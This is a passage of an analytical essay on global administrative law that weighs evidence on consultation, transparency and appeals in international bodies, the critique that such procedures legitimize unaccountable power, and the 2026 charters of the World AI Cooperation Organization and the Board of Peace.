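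Neither Tallberg's group nor Lall measured whether bodies give reasons for their decisions, so their figures do not show how far that duty has spread. The figures also cover only written rules, not how they are used. The carbon market under the Paris Agreement, for example, would probably score well for its grievance process, although it has no publicly listed cases.

### Who comments on financial rules

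Stewart (2014), in *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, argues that global regulators systematically favor powerful states and well-organized economic interests over weaker groups. In financial regulation, mostly businesses respond to public consultations, although anyone can object through them and they ought to help weaker groups.

*The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation* (Pagliari and Young, 2016) draws on responses to consultations held by US, EU and international regulators between 1999 and 2013. The study recorded who responded and whether they agreed with the industry facing regulation. Civil society groups often disagreed with the industry but seldom took part. Businesses outside the industry usually agreed with it, but they responded so often that their occasional objections were the most common source of disagreement.

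Excluding letters from individuals, just under half of the responses to the consultation on Basel II, an earlier version of the Basel Committee's bank capital rules, came from the banking industry. Another 32 percent came from other financial firms, 13 percent from businesses outside finance and about 6 percent from everyone else.

Young and Pagliari (2017), in *Capital united?*, compared business reactions to hundreds of proposed rules in finance, telecommunications, energy, agriculture and pharmaceuticals. When regulators proposed new rules for finance, companies from other sectors often supported the financial industry, and business was more united over these rules than over rules for the other sectors.

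Others probably stay away because capital rules are highly technical, the public rarely pays attention to them, and following an international committee takes staff and money. The financial crisis of 2008 made these rules more prominent, and Pagliari and Young found that it affected how much opposition the industry faced. But the crisis, the complexity of a rule and the type of regulator affected different groups differently, so the industry's opponents were poorly coordinated as well as weak.

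Counting letters does not measure influence, since one good argument from a consumer group could matter more than fifty similar letters from banks. Research on regulators' positions offers some evidence that large banks have an advantage. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues found that smaller banks had no effect on the positions regulators took on international financial rules, even where those banks together had more of the domestic market. The regulators who supported their countries' leading banks tended to be those who had worked at large banks. The need for unanimity then significantly weakened the proposed rules.

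This is evidence of unequal influence, but that influence may not have come through comments. A regulator who once worked at a large bank may share its views before reading its letter. The studies also do not show that consultation made influence more unequal. Without it, large banks would still have had experts, lobbyists and former colleagues in the regulator's office, while their critics would have had even fewer opportunities to object. The data do undermine the claim that inviting comments is enough to make rule-making representative.

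Kingsbury reports that some NGOs have come to doubt participation procedures, which they see as a license for business lobbying. He also notes the longstanding criticism that civil society groups in developing countries lack the resources to use these procedures effectively. The Ngäbe in Panama had this problem with the 30-day comment period for the Barro Blanco dam.

Requests for information come from a different group of people. The World Bank surveyed people who had used its access policy between 2011 and 2016. Academics were overrepresented among the respondents. Of the others, 48 percent were private individuals or civil society groups, 16 percent came from international organizations and 11 percent from governments. Requesters were split fairly evenly between the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the rest of the world. Asking about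 a road project in one's own town takes much less expertise than disputing a formula for bank capital. The subject of a procedure and the effort it takes probably affect who uses it at least as much as the formal right to take part.

### Whether transparency improves results

Few researchers have been able to test whether any of the duties makes an organization work better. Foreign aid allows such a test because donors rate their projects after completion. In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks gathered ratings for 20,686 projects that began between 1956 and 2016 and were financed by seven international institutions and five national aid agencies. The ratings run from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory) and reflect whether a project met its objectives and used resources efficiently.

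The donors adopted access-to-information policies at different times, so Honig and his co-authors could compare changes in ratings at donors that adopted a policy with changes over the same period at donors that did not. Nine of the twelve donors eventually let people appeal a refusal to an independent body.

| Policy | Average change in project rating |
|---|---|
| Any access-to-information policy | +0.02, not statistically significant |
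| Policy with independent appeals | +0.29, statistically significant |

An increase of 0.29 would move a project from the middle of the ranking to almost the 60th percentile. A second method, which allowed for the possibility that more successful donors were more willing to accept appeals, gave a much larger average effect of 0.74. The lower figure is easier to believe because people rarely appeal. The World Bank decided only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019.

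Most of those decisions came after the project had ended, so the appeals could not have improved it directly. Honig and colleagues think that staff prepare projects more carefully when they know someone may later examine their files. They describe an activist from the Turkish city of Bartın who asked the World Bank for information about a disaster recovery project. She lost two appeals because the Bank did not have what she wanted. The local office still spent a lot of time translating and scanning documents, and an employee recalled that the staff "were all frightened". Afterward, the staff paid closer attention to the Bank's rules.

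Other evidence fits this explanation. After people in a country appealed to the World Bank, its later projects there tended to receive better ratings, and staff spent more on preparing and supervising them. The association was stronger if the earlier appeals had succeeded. At the Asian Development Bank, the number of requests per year rose almost fortyfold after it introduced independent appeals, and the share it refused fell by more than 90 percentage points.

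The benefit was larger in countries with a free press and active civil society groups, and close to zero in those with the least corruption and the strongest rule of law. The first result makes sense because someone has to use the policy. The second suggests that appeals help most where other checks on a project are weak, as they are for many global administrative bodies.

All the policies in the study came from twelve donors, so its 20,000 projects provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Donors' own staff produced some of the ratings, although the results held up when the researchers used only ratings from periods in which a donor had an independent evaluation unit. A project can also earn a high rating while treating people unfairly, as when a dam is finished on time and produces the promised electricity but the people it displaced receive too little compensation.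 The finding supports independent review as a means of internal control, but it provides little evidence about whether review protects rights.

### Whether good procedure wins acceptance

Some organizations adopt these procedures hoping that people will accept their authority more readily. Ordinary opinion surveys cannot establish whether this works, because people who already like an organization may also think well of its procedures. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different description of an organization. For example, one group is told that the organization consults the people it affects, and another is told that it does not. If one group then expresses more confidence in the organization, the description is the likely reason.

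Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran an experiment in four countries that varied what people read about how international organizations made decisions and about the results. Both affected how legitimate people considered the organizations. Open procedures can therefore win some support independently of results, but an organization that performs badly cannot count on them to make up for its failures.

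Participants in an experiment of this kind read about an organization's procedures, which few people do in everyday life, so the effect may be smaller outside a survey. The experiment also measures what people believe about an organization, not whether the belief is justified, so a false statement that it consults widely might raise confidence as much as a true one. This possibility is part of what worries critics who think administrative law makes unaccountable power look acceptable.

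Some evidence suggests that organizations respond to outside expectations mainly with words. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2021), in *Replication Data for: Why International Organizations Commit to Liberal Norms*, distinguish between organizations that mention liberal norms and those that commit to them more deeply. Outside standards of legitimacy mostly explained the mentions, while deeper commitments depended more on having democratic member states and on internal arrangements that made new norms easier to promote. Campaigners who persuade an organization to praise transparency may therefore achieve less than those who persuade its member governments to require it.

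## The objection that administrative law legitimizes unaccountable power

Since 2005, critics of global administrative law have feared that it legitimizes regulators, making their power look rightful to the people under it, without making the regulators answer to anyone. Survey experiments suggest that people think better of an international organization when they read that it has open procedures, and they may do so even if the procedures change nothing.

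The American scholar Gerald Frug made a similar point about national administrative law in 1984, describing it as a series of assurances that bureaucracies are under control (Barak-Erez and Perez 2013, *Whose Administrative Law Is It Anyway*). Citizens of a democracy who stop believing these assurances can at least vote the government out, but nobody can vote out the Basel Committee. Supporters of global administrative law openly hope to give global institutions legitimacy, among other things (Vadi 2018, *Global Administrative Law*).

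### What the label does

Marks (2005), in *Naming Global Administrative Law*, begins with a practice of abduction, secret detention, torture and murder that developed in parts of Latin America. In the 1960s and 1970s, people began to insist on calling it "disappearance", and on using "disappear" for something one person does to another. The word connected events that others had been able to dismiss as isolated, and it built support for investigations. Marks suggests that "globalization" and "biodiversity" had similar effects.

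The term "global administrative law" also connects subjects that few people had considered together, such as shrimp certificates, bank capital and doping bans. But it can make the institutions it describes sound more legitimate than they are. "Administrative" suggests that someone with authority assigned the task, as a legislature does for an agency, and "law" suggests that rules bind the people carrying it out. Kingsbury himself asks whether "global" does more than put "a veneer of legitimacy" over huge differences in power. MacDonald adds that naming something still emerging expresses an expectation, and possibly a hope, about what it will become. Readers could easily mistake that hope for a description of how regulators behave now.

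The field's founders saw this danger in 2005, when they warned that describing global governance as administration might entrench those in power or might expose them to criticism. The second possibility is the best answer to the worry that the label legitimizes power. Once people think of the Basel Committee as an administrator, they can ask why nobody can appeal against its decisions, which would be an odd question to ask about a meeting of central bankers. Both sides in the Haiti dispute understood that labels mattered. UN lawyers rejected the cholera victims' claims by calling them political, and Philip Alston responded by classing them with ordinary negligence claims.

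### Procedures that leave unjust rules in place

B. S. Chimni is concerned more with the rules that regulators apply than with words. His *Co-option and Resistance* (2005) argues that a transnational capitalist class shapes international law to its own advantage, and that international institutions are becoming an imperial "global state". If the rules are unjust, fair procedures for applying them may only make the injustice easier to accept. He therefore rejects the decision of the field's founders to study procedure apart from content.

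One of Chimni's examples is the shrimp ruling, which supporters of the field count as a success. Trade panels had rejected unilateral import bans in two earlier disputes, over American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. The 1998 ruling accepted that a government could impose such a ban if it negotiated seriously and treated exporters fairly. Chimni points out that because the duty is only to negotiate, India could attend every meeting and still face the ban if the talks failed. In his view, the exporting countries gained a right to be heard but lost their protection against unilateral bans.

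Chimni also quotes the trade lawyer Greg Shaffer, who wrote that powerful governments can go through the steps of due process without seriously considering anyone's views. Shaffer's evidence was that the State Department had revised its procedures but still required foreign shrimpers to use turtle excluder devices. He leaves out part of the 1999 revision, which let a country qualify with a different program if it was as effective. If hardly any countries have qualified that way, Shaffer is right in practice, but if many have, the ruling changed more than procedure. Chimni also regrets the protection that exporters lost, though anyone who thinks they should never have been free to fish in ways that drown turtles will regret it less.

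The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, provides stronger evidence for the objection. Developing countries could join and vote, but following its work could mean attending twenty committee meetings a year around the world, and many could not afford the fares. According to one report, chairs repeatedly declared a consensus when members obviously disagreed. A trust fund for poorer members began work in March 2004 and had soon supported 37 countries, about a fifth of them new to Codex activities. Complying with the standards cost far more than attending the meetings. A government analysis in Sri Lanka estimated that training the country's 70,000 spice traders would cost about $1.95 million, but the government had budgeted $24,000.

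Even a country that wins an argument at Codex may gain little. WTO law lets an importing country set a stricter standard if it has a scientific justification and has assessed the risk. Chimni concludes that procedures achieve little when the underlying rules can accommodate powerful states. He goes slightly too far, because having to justify a stricter standard is a duty to give reasons, and governments have lost cases over it. The European Community lost one in 1998 over its ban on hormone-treated beef, although the winners, the United States and Canada, were also powerful.

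Companies have also learned to use administrative procedures. Kingsbury reports that drug companies successfully pushed for extensive procedures in the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, and later in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, to protect their products and restrain governments. In 2011 a Philip Morris company in Hong Kong brought an investment claim against Australia over its law on plain cigarette packs. According to Barak-Erez and Perez, the company had bought the group's Australian business only months before the government introduced the law, presumably so that it could sue. Arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights, but by then Australia had spent four years defending a public health measure.

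Chimni also predicts that powerful institutions will not tolerate strong versions of these procedures. The international administrations of Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor fit the prediction. They governed territory much as a state would, but Kingsbury and colleagues found in 2005 that international organizations had refused to let residents challenge their decisions in court or before any independent body stronger than an ombudsperson.

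### The resistance Chimni thinks possible

Chimni still welcomes the field as a "very limited tool of resistance and change". He gives the example of the UN refugee agency, which in 2001 received about 66,000 individual claims for refugee status, more than the United States did. Campaign groups complained that the agency relied on secret evidence, gave rejected applicants no reasons and offered no independent appeal. In September 2005 it published its first comprehensive procedural standards, which recognized the need for legal aid and for giving applicants reasons. It made little progress on secret evidence and said it lacked the resources for an independent appeal. Chimni is nonetheless more hopeful about refugees than about food standards, because refugee law already protects individuals and a fairer procedure would help them get that protection.

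His evidence from India concerns people who had little access to courts. In 2001 the village council of Janawad, in the state of Rajasthan, had its spending on public works painted on a wall. The figures mattered because people organized around them. Residents protested, and a public hearing exposed fraud and nonexistent works worth seven million rupees. A government investigation later confirmed the fraud.

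Chimni lists seven conditions under which procedures can help weaker groups. Two concern the content of the law, which should be progressive and have a strong human rights dimension. The others include money and technical help for poor participants, a worldwide treaty on access to information, and groups that campaign for the people affected. Lall's findings on international NGOs support the last of these. They also partly support Chimni's fears about who sets the agenda, because groups from the largest economies played such a large part.

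According to Kingsbury, by 2017 Chimni's own program included adherence to global administrative law as one way to make international institutions more democratic, though he still thought the field offered only a partial approach. This is a smaller change of mind than it may seem, because in 2005 he objected to procedural reform without reform of the rules.

### Whose principles become universal

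In *Global Administrative Law: The Quest for Principles and Values*, the British public lawyer Carol Harlow (2006) examines four possible sources of shared principles for the field: the procedural principles of national administrative law, the rule-of-law values favored by free traders, the good-governance values of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and human rights. She concludes that a universal set of principles is hard to identify and "not especially desirable". She considers administrative law mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests, and thinks it may harm developing economies. She also dislikes the "juridification" of politics, in which tribunals take over questions that governments and voters used to debate.

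The lending conditions of the World Bank and the IMF fit her argument well. Kingsbury and colleagues noted in 2005 that the Bank's good-governance policies had led to extensive codes on how borrowing countries should run their administrations, including procedural guarantees for businesses. A government that badly needs a loan can hardly refuse them. Hearings and appeals also require trained staff, who are scarce in poor countries. Foreign investors may be better able to use these procedures than local farmers.

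But this criticism concerns what international bodies demand of poor states, and it has much less force when poor states make the demands. India wanted the Codex trust fund to concentrate on helping developing countries attend meetings, and objected when the fund's managers gave it broader goals. In 2008 Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, said in a conference's opening address that global administrative law was "an idea whose time has come", a view he attributed to his experience representing his country at the IMF, the World Bank and other bodies. An opening address is weak evidence, but Manuel is unlikely to have been defending Western interests.

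Harlow's point about tribunals is harder to answer. A judge who rules on a regulator's procedures may end up making policy, and poor countries have few of the specialist lawyers who argue such cases. Still, diplomacy often helps only people whose government is willing to act for them. Sweden's diplomats got two of its citizens off the terrorism list in 2002, but Yassin Kadi had to rely on lawyers.

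### Accountable to whom, and for what

A regulator can also answer to the wrong people. As Krisch pointed out, administrative procedures do not settle which of a regulator's constituencies comes first. A regulator can therefore choose the audience that is easiest to satisfy and truthfully call itself accountable, which makes its power easier to legitimize. For instance, the UN carbon market under the Paris Agreement lets project developers appeal but does not let campaigners appeal in their own name.

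Krisch would rather have the constituencies keep challenging one another than have one authority settle the matter. European judges mounted such a challenge when they refused to treat the Security Council's decision on Kadi as final. The Council then improved its procedure without conceding that the judges had any authority over it. This approach works best for people with leverage. Kadi had leverage through the European courts, but the Ngäbe in Panama had none over the carbon market's Executive Board.

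MacDonald sees an advantage in leaving such questions open. He describes global administrative law as "pure instrumentality", a set of tools that people can use without first agreeing on a world constitution. The legal scholar Danielle Rached objects to treating accountability this way, arguing that if the field ignores larger and more controversial political ideals, anyone can manipulate it and nobody has a reliable reason to support it.

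A tool that anyone can use has some merit when people disagree about ideals. The activist in Bartın who asked the World Bank for documents did not need a theory of global democracy, and neither did the staff who had to translate the documents. But Rached is right that whoever designs a procedure has to choose its purpose. A complaints office meant to help a board control its staff may reasonably report in private, while one meant to protect complainants should at least tell them what it found. "Pure instrumentality" gives no reason to prefer either purpose.

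Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, argued in 2007 that managerial thinking makes political choices look technical. Specialists divide the world into fields such as trade, environment and human rights, each with its own institutions and preferences. A ship carrying hazardous chemicals can be classified as a trade matter or an environmental one, and the classification largely determines whose interests prevail. Administrative procedures can add to the problem by inviting comments on details after officials have made the important choice.

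Requirements for reasons and review can also bring a political choice into the open. When arbitrators suspended the testosterone rules in Dutee Chand's case, athletics officials had to show how large an advantage they thought would justify excluding a woman from women's races. Legal scholar Joseph Weiler, whom Vadi cites, credits global administrative law with a method for criticizing and reforming international organizations. The procedures also did not always replace open political debate, since before 2002 fifteen governments decided in private who should stay on the terrorism list.

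### Stewart on disregard

In 2014 Stewart recast the problem as disregard, an unjustified failure to give weight to people's interests. He sees it both in the bias inside regulators and in the overall pattern of regulation, where regimes that serve powerful interests tend to be effective, while those that would protect weaker people are often feeble or do not exist.

Accepting that some regimes are missing means accepting much of Chimni's case, since a fair hearing at an existing body does not help people whose problem no body handles. Stewart's approach also draws attention to people whom legal disputes tend to leave out. The litigation over the Al-Barakaat money-transfer network concerned the network and the men whom the Security Council had listed. Stewart notes that tens of thousands of Somalis lost access to the money they depended on from relatives abroad, and that Al-Barakaat was Somalia's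 largest employer. A family in Mogadishu that lost its income could not petition even today's Ombudsperson, because its name was never on the list.

Stewart looks for remedies in participation and responsiveness as well as accountability. He criticizes the UN for not seriously considering a standing system of compensation, which he says would give the UN an incentive to take care. He also points to a proposal that the IMF take public comments on loan conditions and explain its final choice, instead of settling the conditions in talks with the borrowing government.

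He also observes that a body can disregard people in its procedures without disregarding their interests. A drug regulator might never consult patients in villages and still protect them well. The opposite case, in which a regulator hears people at length and then gives their interests no weight, is the important one for the charge that administrative law legitimizes unaccountable power.

### How to recognize a decorative procedure

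A procedure legitimates power without constraining it only if it persuades people whose opposition would otherwise matter to accept the body's power, and they don't notice that the body's conduct is unchanged. That conduct includes what officials do because they expect a challenge. The procedure does harm, beyond wasting time, only if it also takes the place of something better.

A garment factory in Karachi came close to meeting all these conditions. In August 2012 Ali Enterprises obtained a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for decent workplaces that requires firms to take effective steps to prevent accidents. About three weeks later a fire there killed nearly 300 workers. The windows had bars and only one exit was open. A buyer abroad would have seen only the certificate, not the bars that were visible to the workers. Barak-Erez and Perez ask, without answering, whether the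 Pakistani authorities had also come to rely on private certification, which would mean that it had displaced a public duty to inspect.

Few international procedures meet these conditions so fully. Outsiders' access had grown for years, but Kingsbury reports that by about 2015 hardly any national politician championed "global governance" as a goal. If officials hoped that open procedures would make global governance popular, they failed. Sometimes a small audience matters more than the public. For example, an organization that satisfies the judges under the European Court of Human Rights' equivalent protection test gains legal protection, so the judges have a strong reason to examine how a procedure works in practice.

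People might not be better off without procedures that only make power look accountable. The UN gave Haiti's cholera victims no hearing, so it could not use one to defend its conduct. The resulting embarrassment contributed to an apology, but it led to very little money for the victims.

Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish a constraint from a decoration.

| Evidence | Suggests a constraint | Suggests a decoration |
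|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Some decisions change, including ones that powerful members wanted | Objections lead to longer explanations of the same decisions |
| Preparation | Staff work differently because someone may challenge them | Staff work as they did before |
| Users | People whom the body harms can and do use the procedure | Mostly well-funded insiders use it |
| Control | Outsiders run it and publish the results | The body under challenge sets the fees, chooses the reviewers or keeps the results private |
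| Reaction of powerful members | They try to weaken or avoid it | They praise it and give up nothing |

A low success rate for appeals may mean that reviewers are timid or that the original decisions were good. An unused procedure is even harder to interpret. The Paris carbon market lists no appeals, which might be because participants are satisfied, there have been few decisions so far, or the fee is high. Researchers could find out more by interviewing people who were entitled to appeal but did not.

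Shaffer doubts that an international body can tell whether national officials really took foreign interests into account. He is probably right about any single decision, since officials can always write that they considered an objection. A long series of decisions is more revealing, especially if the regulator publishes which objections led to which changes. The best evidence comes from comparing similar bodies with and without a procedure, and the study of aid projects by Honig, Lall and Parks comes closest to doing this. Its results support the critics' view of transparency that nobody can enforce, but contradict their view of transparency backed by independent appeals, at least as far as project quality is concerned.

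The same procedure can constrain power and also legitimize it. Kingsbury accepts that global administrative law both softened the security measures that followed September 11, 2001, and helped to legitimize them. The Ombudsperson has helped dozens of people get off the terrorism list, which also makes the list easier to defend. The added legitimacy is justified if the list has become fairer, but not when governments cite the Ombudsperson to defend other sanctions lists, whose targets have no such reviewer.

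In 2020 Kingsbury wrote that whether these procedures are "mere window-dressing" or useful to weaker groups depends partly on case-by-case struggles. He added that progressive advocates had used them effectively in some programs but had made no progress in many others. This is a fair reading of a mixed record, but it gives a campaigner little help in deciding which procedures are worth the effort. It is probably best to check first who controls a procedure and who can afford to use it, because both are visible before anyone files a complaint.

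Kingsbury also reports that powerful interests have sometimes bypassed these procedures by moving to another institution, making informal arrangements or acting alone. They would have had less reason to do so if the procedures had not constrained them. But villagers or exporters who have won the right to a hearing at one institution do not automatically get one at the next.

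## Two charters of 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization and the Board of Peace

Governments that dislike an institution's procedures can found a new one. China and the United States each led such an effort in 2026. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai on July 16, is supposed to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. The Board of Peace, which President Donald Trump launched in Davos in January, is supposed to bring peace to areas in conflict, beginning with Gaza. Both came after the four duties had lost much of their political support.

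### Why support grew and then weakened

Kingsbury gives five reasons why the duties spread between about 1990 and 2015. International institutions multiplied after the Cold War, and many people doubted their right to exercise so much power. The security measures that followed September 11, 2001, led to demands for safeguards, as in the Kadi case. Economic bodies gained influence, especially after the financial crisis of 2008, and both those who wanted to strengthen them and those who wanted to restrain them called for better procedures. Development policy moved beyond the "Washington Consensus" of free markets and limited government toward an agenda that included accountable institutions. Finally, some groups in developing countries hoped to use international procedures to change policy at home.

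The distribution of power helped too. The United States and its allies dominated many institutions in this period, and campaigners from Europe and North America founded new regulatory bodies using methods that had worked for them at home. Kingsbury thinks this dominance is very unlikely to return.

By about 2015, many people associated "global governance" with American interests, rule by experts, rising inequality and the evasion of national democracy. Global governance also seemed to do little about the most serious global risks. Trump won the 2016 election while campaigning against trade agreements. His first administration left several international agreements and bodies, and his second has done so on a larger scale. The United States also blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, as it had begun to do under President Obama. As a result, the tribunal that had ruled on shrimp imports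 could not hear new appeals after December 2019.

China's leaders still speak favorably of global governance, but Kingsbury observes that they use the term differently, confident that states, and certainly China, will keep control of policy. Many countries have also restricted international campaign groups and their foreign funding. If Lall is right that such groups drive reform, those restrictions reduce the pressure on international bodies to answer to outsiders.

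Kingsbury offers an interpretation of recent history, and nobody has tested his five reasons against one another. Political enthusiasm for such procedures has also declined more clearly than the procedures have. In 2024 the Paris carbon market adopted its appeal process, and the Security Council gave its focal point a larger role. But both changes followed years of criticism and negotiation, while the founders of WAICO and the Board of Peace could decide more freely how much to promise.

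### What the Shanghai agreement provides

The text of WAICO's agreement was not yet public two days after the signing, according to *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026). Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, later described its main provisions. Article 2 sets four aims: making AI available to everyone, expanding cooperation in a fair and open environment, narrowing the gap in access between countries, and dealing jointly with AI's risks. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI. The organization's functions include matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, training, joint research, support for open-source AI, and coordination of national strategies, rules and technical standards.

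The functions Magliveras lists do not include licensing companies, inspecting laboratories or punishing governments. A writer on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog had proposed a WAICO that could monitor compliance and would include experts and civil society, but the governments in Shanghai chose a much weaker organization.

The organization's two organs are the Council, where the member states meet and make decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson each year, taking fair geographical balance into account. Two-thirds of the members must attend for a meeting to be valid. The Council should decide by consensus, but if every effort to reach it has failed, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

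Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organization of 29. The correct number is 14, since a quorum would be 20 members and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua and other media. At that size, a quorum would be 26 members and 18 votes could carry a decision. Abstentions might lower the number further, as they did when the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani.

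The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China ratified first, when the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved the agreement on November 6. Magliveras warns that in an organization of three, two members would make a quorum and a single vote could settle a matter. That could happen only if the other member present abstained. A more realistic danger is that a few early members could adopt the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations, which it still has to do, before most signatories have ratified. Countries that joined later would then need a two-thirds majority, or a consensus, to change them.

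Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but still owes whatever it had already agreed to pay. Members' contributions follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, one of the administrative unions that governments created in the nineteenth century. The organization can also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these outside contributions, which may not restrict or distort the organization's purposes.

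### How the agreement compares with the four duties

Magliveras does not say whether the agreement covers immunity or any duty to publish, give reasons or allow review. An organization based in Shanghai will presumably need an agreement with China on its legal protection there. The provisions he does describe show where each duty would matter.

- **Transparency** would be most useful for the money. A company that sells AI models could help finance the body that coordinates technical standards for them. The ban on contributions that distort the organization's purposes is a sensible safeguard, but outsiders can check whether the Council respects it only if they know who has paid and on what terms.
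- **Participation** is clearest for governments. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Working groups might later hear from researchers, companies and campaign groups, if the Council wants them to.
- **Reasons** would matter to a country whose application the Council rejected. Magliveras finds no criteria for membership in the agreement, so an applicant could not easily tell whether the Council had treated it fairly.
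- **Review** has fewer obvious uses for now, because the organization does not appear to decide the rights of any person or firm. It would become more important if the Council began to choose which countries or companies benefited from its projects.

Few powers also mean less need for procedure. WAICO's training courses would hardly justify an appeals panel.

Like the Codex food standards, WAICO's standards could gain force from other rules, for example if members wrote them into national law or required them in public contracts. A developer whom nobody had consulted might then lose business. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could also produce binding principles without a new treaty, which might influence the UN's own AI panel and dialogue. This is speculative, because he does not identify an article that would give the Council this power. But a working group that drafts standards could easily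 invite comments and publish its answers, whether or not the standards are binding.

### Supporters and critics of WAICO

Supporters mostly defend the organization by arguing that it gives more countries a say. At the conference that followed the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, though Hárs notes that he did not explicitly endorse it. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits the organization with giving developing countries a stronger voice and mentions 5,000 training places for them.

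WAICO addresses some of Chimni's complaints about older institutions. Poor countries had little part in designing the World Bank or the IMF, but they are founding members of WAICO and have a vote. Their influence is less certain, since China proposed the organization, hosts it and can offer other members technology they need.

The membership also limits what WAICO can do. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and all European Union members stayed out of the first signing, so the organization has no obvious authority over American AI companies. Ten African countries signed, which Hárs considers surprisingly few given China's influence there.

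Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, thinks WAICO could matter even with modest powers. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that institutions shape what people accept as good practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information seem normal, and that its members will promote Chinese approaches in more influential bodies. Hárs adds that official statements about WAICO did not mention human rights, apart from references to safety that might be stretched to include them.

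Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, doubts that norms are the best place to start. She sees WAICO so far mostly as a container for projects China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the use of Chinese models and equipment than through official documents. If she is right, procedures for drafting standards would miss much of the organization's influence, and openness about contracts and gifts would be more useful.

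China's earlier record suggests that its institutions can have these duties. Kingsbury notes that China broadly followed the established model for development banks when it initiated the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The bank later introduced a complaints procedure for people affected by its projects. But the roads and power plants that such a bank finances may harm identifiable neighbors. Other development banks already offered these people a complaints office, while WAICO has no such model to follow.

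### The Board of Peace and its chairman

The Board of Peace can affect people's lives much more than the World AI Cooperation Organization can. In Resolution 2803 of November 2025, the UN Security Council welcomed it as a transitional administration for Gaza and authorized it to work there until the end of 2027. The charter that Trump and other leaders signed in Davos on January 22, 2026, does not mention Gaza and extends the Board's mission to any area "affected or threatened by conflict".

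The Board of Peace charter names Trump as the first chairman. He represents the United States in a separate role, and no provision ties the chairmanship to the American presidency, so he could remain chairman after leaving office. The chairman has powers over almost every decision.

| Matter | Role of member states | Role of the chairman |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Accept or decline an invitation | Decides whom to invite |
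| Staying beyond three years | Automatic for those that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year | Decides whether to renew the others |
| Expulsion | Can block it by a two-thirds majority | Decides |
| Agenda | May comment on the Executive Board's draft | Approves it |
| Decisions of the full Board | Majority of those present and voting | Must approve them, and can break ties |
| Executive Board | None in choosing its members | Selects and removes them, and can veto their decisions |
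| Meaning of the charter | Settle disputes amicably if possible | Has the final word |
| Amendments | Two-thirds majority, or unanimity for the main chapters | Must confirm them |
| Succession | None | Names his own successor |
| Dissolution | None | Can end the organization whenever he considers it appropriate |

The Executive Board can replace the chairman only for incapacity, and only by a unanimous vote. Otherwise the chairman leaves only by resigning. The members of the Board of Peace cannot remove the chairman for any reason, including misconduct or incompetence, whereas the OPCW's members could vote Bustani out, even if they did so unlawfully.

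The charter retains traces of the four duties. It provides for "notice and comment", the American term for public consultation on draft rules, but only member governments may comment, and only on the agenda. The Executive Board must report to the members every quarter but need not publish the reports. It must also authorize whatever "controls and oversight mechanisms" it finds necessary or appropriate for budgets, accounts and payments. That leaves the choice of auditor, if there is one, to people whom the chairman appoints and can dismiss.

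The charter does not require the chairman to give reasons for expelling a member or vetoing a decision. Review is even weaker, because if a government argued that its expulsion broke the charter, the chairman would decide the dispute as "the final authority regarding the meaning, interpretation, and application of this Charter". The other members could block the expulsion only by a two-thirds majority, a political judgment that might have little to do with whether the expulsion was lawful.

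The Board of Peace's charter provides no procedure for people outside the organization, so a family in Gaza whose land was taken for a reconstruction project could not use it to complain. The charter leaves the organization's immunities to agreements with the countries where it works, and does not require it to provide a way to settle private claims. The UN does have such a duty, which Haiti's cholera victims could at least cite. The chairman has exclusive authority to set up subsidiary bodies, so he could create a complaints office, but he could also close it.

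In Resolution 2803, the Security Council asks the Board for a written report every six months, which provides one outside check on its work in Gaza. The reports may contain useful information, but the United States can veto any resolution that would act on them.

### The case for speed

The preamble to the Board of Peace's charter calls for a "more nimble and effective international peace-building body" and for the courage to depart from institutions that have often failed. The Board's defenders can cite the fruitless talks on carbon market appeals and the Security Council's eight-month deadlock over committee chairs. People need water, shelter and hospitals quickly after a war, and a chairman who can approve a plan and attract large contributions might help them sooner than a committee that waits for consensus.

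States also join the Board voluntarily and may leave at any time by written notice. A government that dislikes the chairman's decisions can therefore protect itself by leaving, although this may not help one that has already paid a billion dollars. On this view, the members have knowingly accepted strong leadership in return for results.

The argument from consent does not extend to people in Gaza, who did not sign the charter and cannot withdraw from it. The argument from speed is better, but it can justify only some of the chairman's powers, such as approving urgent projects alone. Interpreting the charter, choosing the successor and deciding who remains a member are not usually urgent. Review can also follow a decision without delaying it, as when the Security Council freezes a terrorism suspect's assets and the Ombudsperson examines the case later.

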